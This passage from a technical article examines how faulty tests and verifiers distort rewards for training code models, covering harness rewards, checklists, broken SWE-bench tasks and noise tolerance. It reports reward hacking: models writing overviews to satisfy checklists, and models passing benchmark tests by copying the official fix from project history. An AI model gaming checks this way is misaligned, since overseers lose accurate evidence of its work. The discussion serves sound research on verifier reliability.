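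Each of these error rates was measured on a fixed collection of programs. The competition benchmark *AetherCode* (2025) reports that its tests make no mistakes on its collected solutions after experts improved the tests by hand. A model in training can still write a wrong program unlike any in the collection, and training will favour that program if it passes. Mirage, the reward with one bad spot that expert runs never reached, had the same weakness.

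### Paying the test writer only for useful tests

Programs known to be correct or faulty can also provide the reward for a model that writes tests. In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) train models to write a test harness, made up of code that generates inputs and a function that checks the outputs. During training, they run each harness on a correct program and a faulty one for the same problem.

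The harness earns 1 if the right program passes and the faulty one fails. It earns 0.1 if at least one input makes the two programs give different outputs but the checking function returns the wrong result. It earns 0 in all other cases, and whenever its inputs crash the right program. In the following invented example, the task is to sort a list and the faulty program drops repeated numbers.

| Inputs | Condition in the checking function | Right program | Faulty program | Reward |
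|---|---|---|---|---|
| some lists with repeats | sorted, with the same numbers as the input | passes | fails | 1 |
| some lists with repeats | sorted | passes | passes | 0.1 |
| some lists with repeats | each number larger than the one before | fails | passes | 0.1 |
| no repeats | any | same output as the faulty program | same output as the right program | 0 |

A model cannot do well by rejecting everything, because the right program would fail too. Accepting everything is no better.

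After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote harnesses that correctly exposed the fault in 70% of cases on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 55% for an untrained model eight times its size. The trained model's rate fell to 37% when the faulty programs came from a stronger model not used in training. On Codeforces problems in that harder test, 27% of the harnesses rejected the correct program. The harnesses were still useful for choosing between answers. Picking whichever of eight programs passed the most tests raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 63.5% to 69.5%.

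Liu and colleagues define a fault as any difference from the reference program's output. On a problem with many valid answers, such as topological sorting, a harness could therefore earn the full reward while accepting only the reference's exact order. Testing the harness on several correct programs that print different valid orders would expose this.

### Code for what code can check

Most instructions to a chat model have no test suite. A user might want a friendly email that mentions a deadline and has no more than three commas. Code can count commas but cannot judge friendliness, so *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) combines a judge model with checking programs. A language model turns the instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions, each weighted by importance. Another model judges the answer on each question with a score from 0 to 100,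 and the method averages 25 such scores. The method adds a checking program only if the model that writes it is highly confident that code can verify the requirement exactly. The program gives 0 or 100, and the method averages this with the judge's score.

Averaging the program's score with the judge's weakens the one part of the reward that can be exact. Suppose an email has five commas, so the program gives 0, but the judge miscounts and gives 90. The requirement gets 45, and a high score for warm tone can make up for the rest. Averaging does protect against a faulty program, which matters because the method doesn't separately test the programs it generates.

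The researchers built checklists for 130,000 instructions and used the checklist scores to choose the better of two answers as training data. On InFoBench, which breaks instructions into separate requirements, the share of requirements a 7B model met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. On IFEval, whose requirements code can check, the model's average score rose from 77.3 to 78.6, whereas training with two standard reward models lowered it to 76.0.

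In early versions, some models learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied enough of the checklist questions. In response, the researchers added a requirement with the maximum weight to every checklist, that the answer address the request directly and suit its context.

It is hard to tell how much of an instruction a checklist covers. Researchers compared checklists written from the instruction alone with checklists based on how sample answers failed. They rated the failure-based checklists more comprehensive on 50 instructions, 82 to 74, but GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive on a larger set, 65 to 69.

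### Established tests that reject correct work

Tests written by people can have the same faults. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem, then uses the project's tests to check the model's repair. People had reviewed all 500 of its tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended moving to the newer SWE-bench Pro. The technology blog Useful Machines reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working repairs.

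OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests can cause such failures, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If every other task were sound, the faulty ones would still make up about 16% of the 500 tasks.

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks, according to the news site NeuronFeed, so roughly 220 would be affected. One cause was tests that enforce a specific implementation. For instance, a test might call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so only a model that guesses the name can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that some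 models passed the tests by copying the official fix from the project's change history.

OpenAI uses these benchmarks to measure models, not to train them. But tests from real projects are also an obvious source of training rewards, and rewarding a model for correctly guessing hidden details trains it to guess. Careful human review evidently did not remove such faults, so a test suite's origin is poor evidence of its error rates.

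### How much error training tolerates

Some researchers think training can tolerate a lot of verifier error. In an experiment from April 2026, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models on programming tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. With up to 20% flipped, results stayed within about one point of those from clean rewards.

A short calculation shows why. If the tests accept 95% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones, purely by chance, a trainee that is right with probability p earns on average

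0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p

The average reward still rises with p, so the noisy reward ranks trainees in the same order as a perfect one. Noise slows learning but does not change what the model should learn. On the 4,000 CodeContests problems with nearly useless tests, the slope is between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of 0.85, so the model can learn little from the reward.

Real test suites make systematic errors. For example, a suite with only small inputs always accepts programs that are too slow for large ones, so a model that always writes slow programs earns the full reward. A 10% false acceptance rate is harmless on average if the errors are random, but if they all come from one type of wrong program that the suite always accepts, the model will learn to write that type.

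The broader claim comes from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026). Its verifiers were language models rather than code. They judged whether answers to medical, legal and financial questions met the criteria in a rubric written for each question. The researchers used each of 12 verifiers to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as references for measuring each verifier's accuracy and later graded the trained models.

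More accurate verifiers did not reliably produce better models. On one set of medical questions, the 8B model scored 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B as the verifier and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B had agreed more closely with the references. Gemma 4 26B came within about one point of the best verifier on average, at roughly 1% of the references' grading cost.

This is good evidence that an expensive verifier is often unnecessary, but weaker evidence that verifier errors are harmless. Two verifiers with similar F1 scores had very different effects on training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76 against the references. The model trained with Gemma as its verifier was among the best, while the one trained with Qwen3 8B did worse than before training. In the Qwen3 8B run, the verifier was the same model as the trainee,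 so it may have overlooked the trainee's characteristic mistakes, but the researchers did not test this.

The study has other limits, most of which Plesner and colleagues acknowledge. They did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small gaps may be due to chance. They never trained with a reference model as verifier, and they did not test specifically for reward hacking. The references are themselves language models, and although two experts found no errors in 50 of Claude's verdicts, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

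For code, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring figures in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They used the public tests that come with each problem as the verifier and judged its verdicts against the full tests. On CodeContests, the public tests rejected 91% of the wrong programs written by Qwen3-4B, yet 21% of the programs that passed were wrong. On TACO, they rejected 88% of the wrong programs, but 65% of those that passed were wrong. Since the public tests are almost equally strict on both benchmarks, the difference comes mostly from the model's accuracy, which these figures imply was about 25% on CodeContests and 6% on TACO.

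Xu and colleagues therefore stop rewarding programs for passing. Their method only makes failing programs less likely, with a stronger penalty when other programs in the same group have passed. After training this way on public tests, Qwen3-4B solved 50.5% of CodeContests problems within 16 attempts, compared with 43.8% after ordinary GRPO and 41.2% without training.

The method assumes that any program that fails a test is wrong. This is reasonable for examples printed in a problem statement, but not for the original CodeContests suite or SWE-bench Pro, where the method would penalize correct solutions. Which error a training method can tolerate, accepting wrong solutions or rejecting correct ones, depends on where the tests come from.

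### When no right program exists

Both CodeContests+ and HARDTESTGEN need a program known to be correct, and He and colleagues had one for only 68% of the problems they collected. Newly invented problems usually have none, so they tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a slow program that tries every possibility. For a word game in which certain blank cards can stand for any of seven letters, the program tries every combination. It is too slow for long words but easy to get right, and it can compute the expected outputs for ten small inputs. An eleventh test uses the largest input the problem allows, and a program passes if it prints any output within the time limit.

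On 165 problems with known verdicts, these tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of right ones. A simpler method, in which a model wrote inputs and outputs together, accepted 32.5% and rejected 2.6%. If the model being trained is right 30% of the time, about 30% of rewards would go to wrong programs with the slow reference program and 44% with the simpler method. A fast program that goes wrong only on large inputs, for example because a number overflows, would pass all eleven tests.

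The slow program also depends on one reading of the problem statement. If Claude misreads the statement, every expected output will be based on the misreading, and the validator may well contain the same error, as we explained for rewards and metrics in the LEARN-Opt section. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024) looks for invalid tests by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning, since high variation suggests that the model is guessing. This check is unlikely to find a consistent misreading, because the answers would vary little.

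Filtering can also discard the most useful training data. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had one model write problems, solutions and tests, then trained a 7B model on the solutions that passed. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by about 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse, because the extra tests removed mostly hard problems. Accepting solutions that passed 70% of the tests helped when the tests were thorough and hurt when they were basic.

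None of these methods measures the error rates on problems that have no reference program. The 17.7% and 2.2% come from problems where the correct verdicts were known, and problems without a reference may be vaguer or harder. The remaining option is to have a person judge a sample of answers that the tests accepted, preferably from late in training, when the model being trained has had time to find loopholes. If 10 out of 50 accepted answers are wrong, the true share of wrong answers among those accepted is probably between about 10% and 33%. This estimate is rough, but it describes the model's own answers. Estimating false rejections requires a separate sample of answers that failed the tests.
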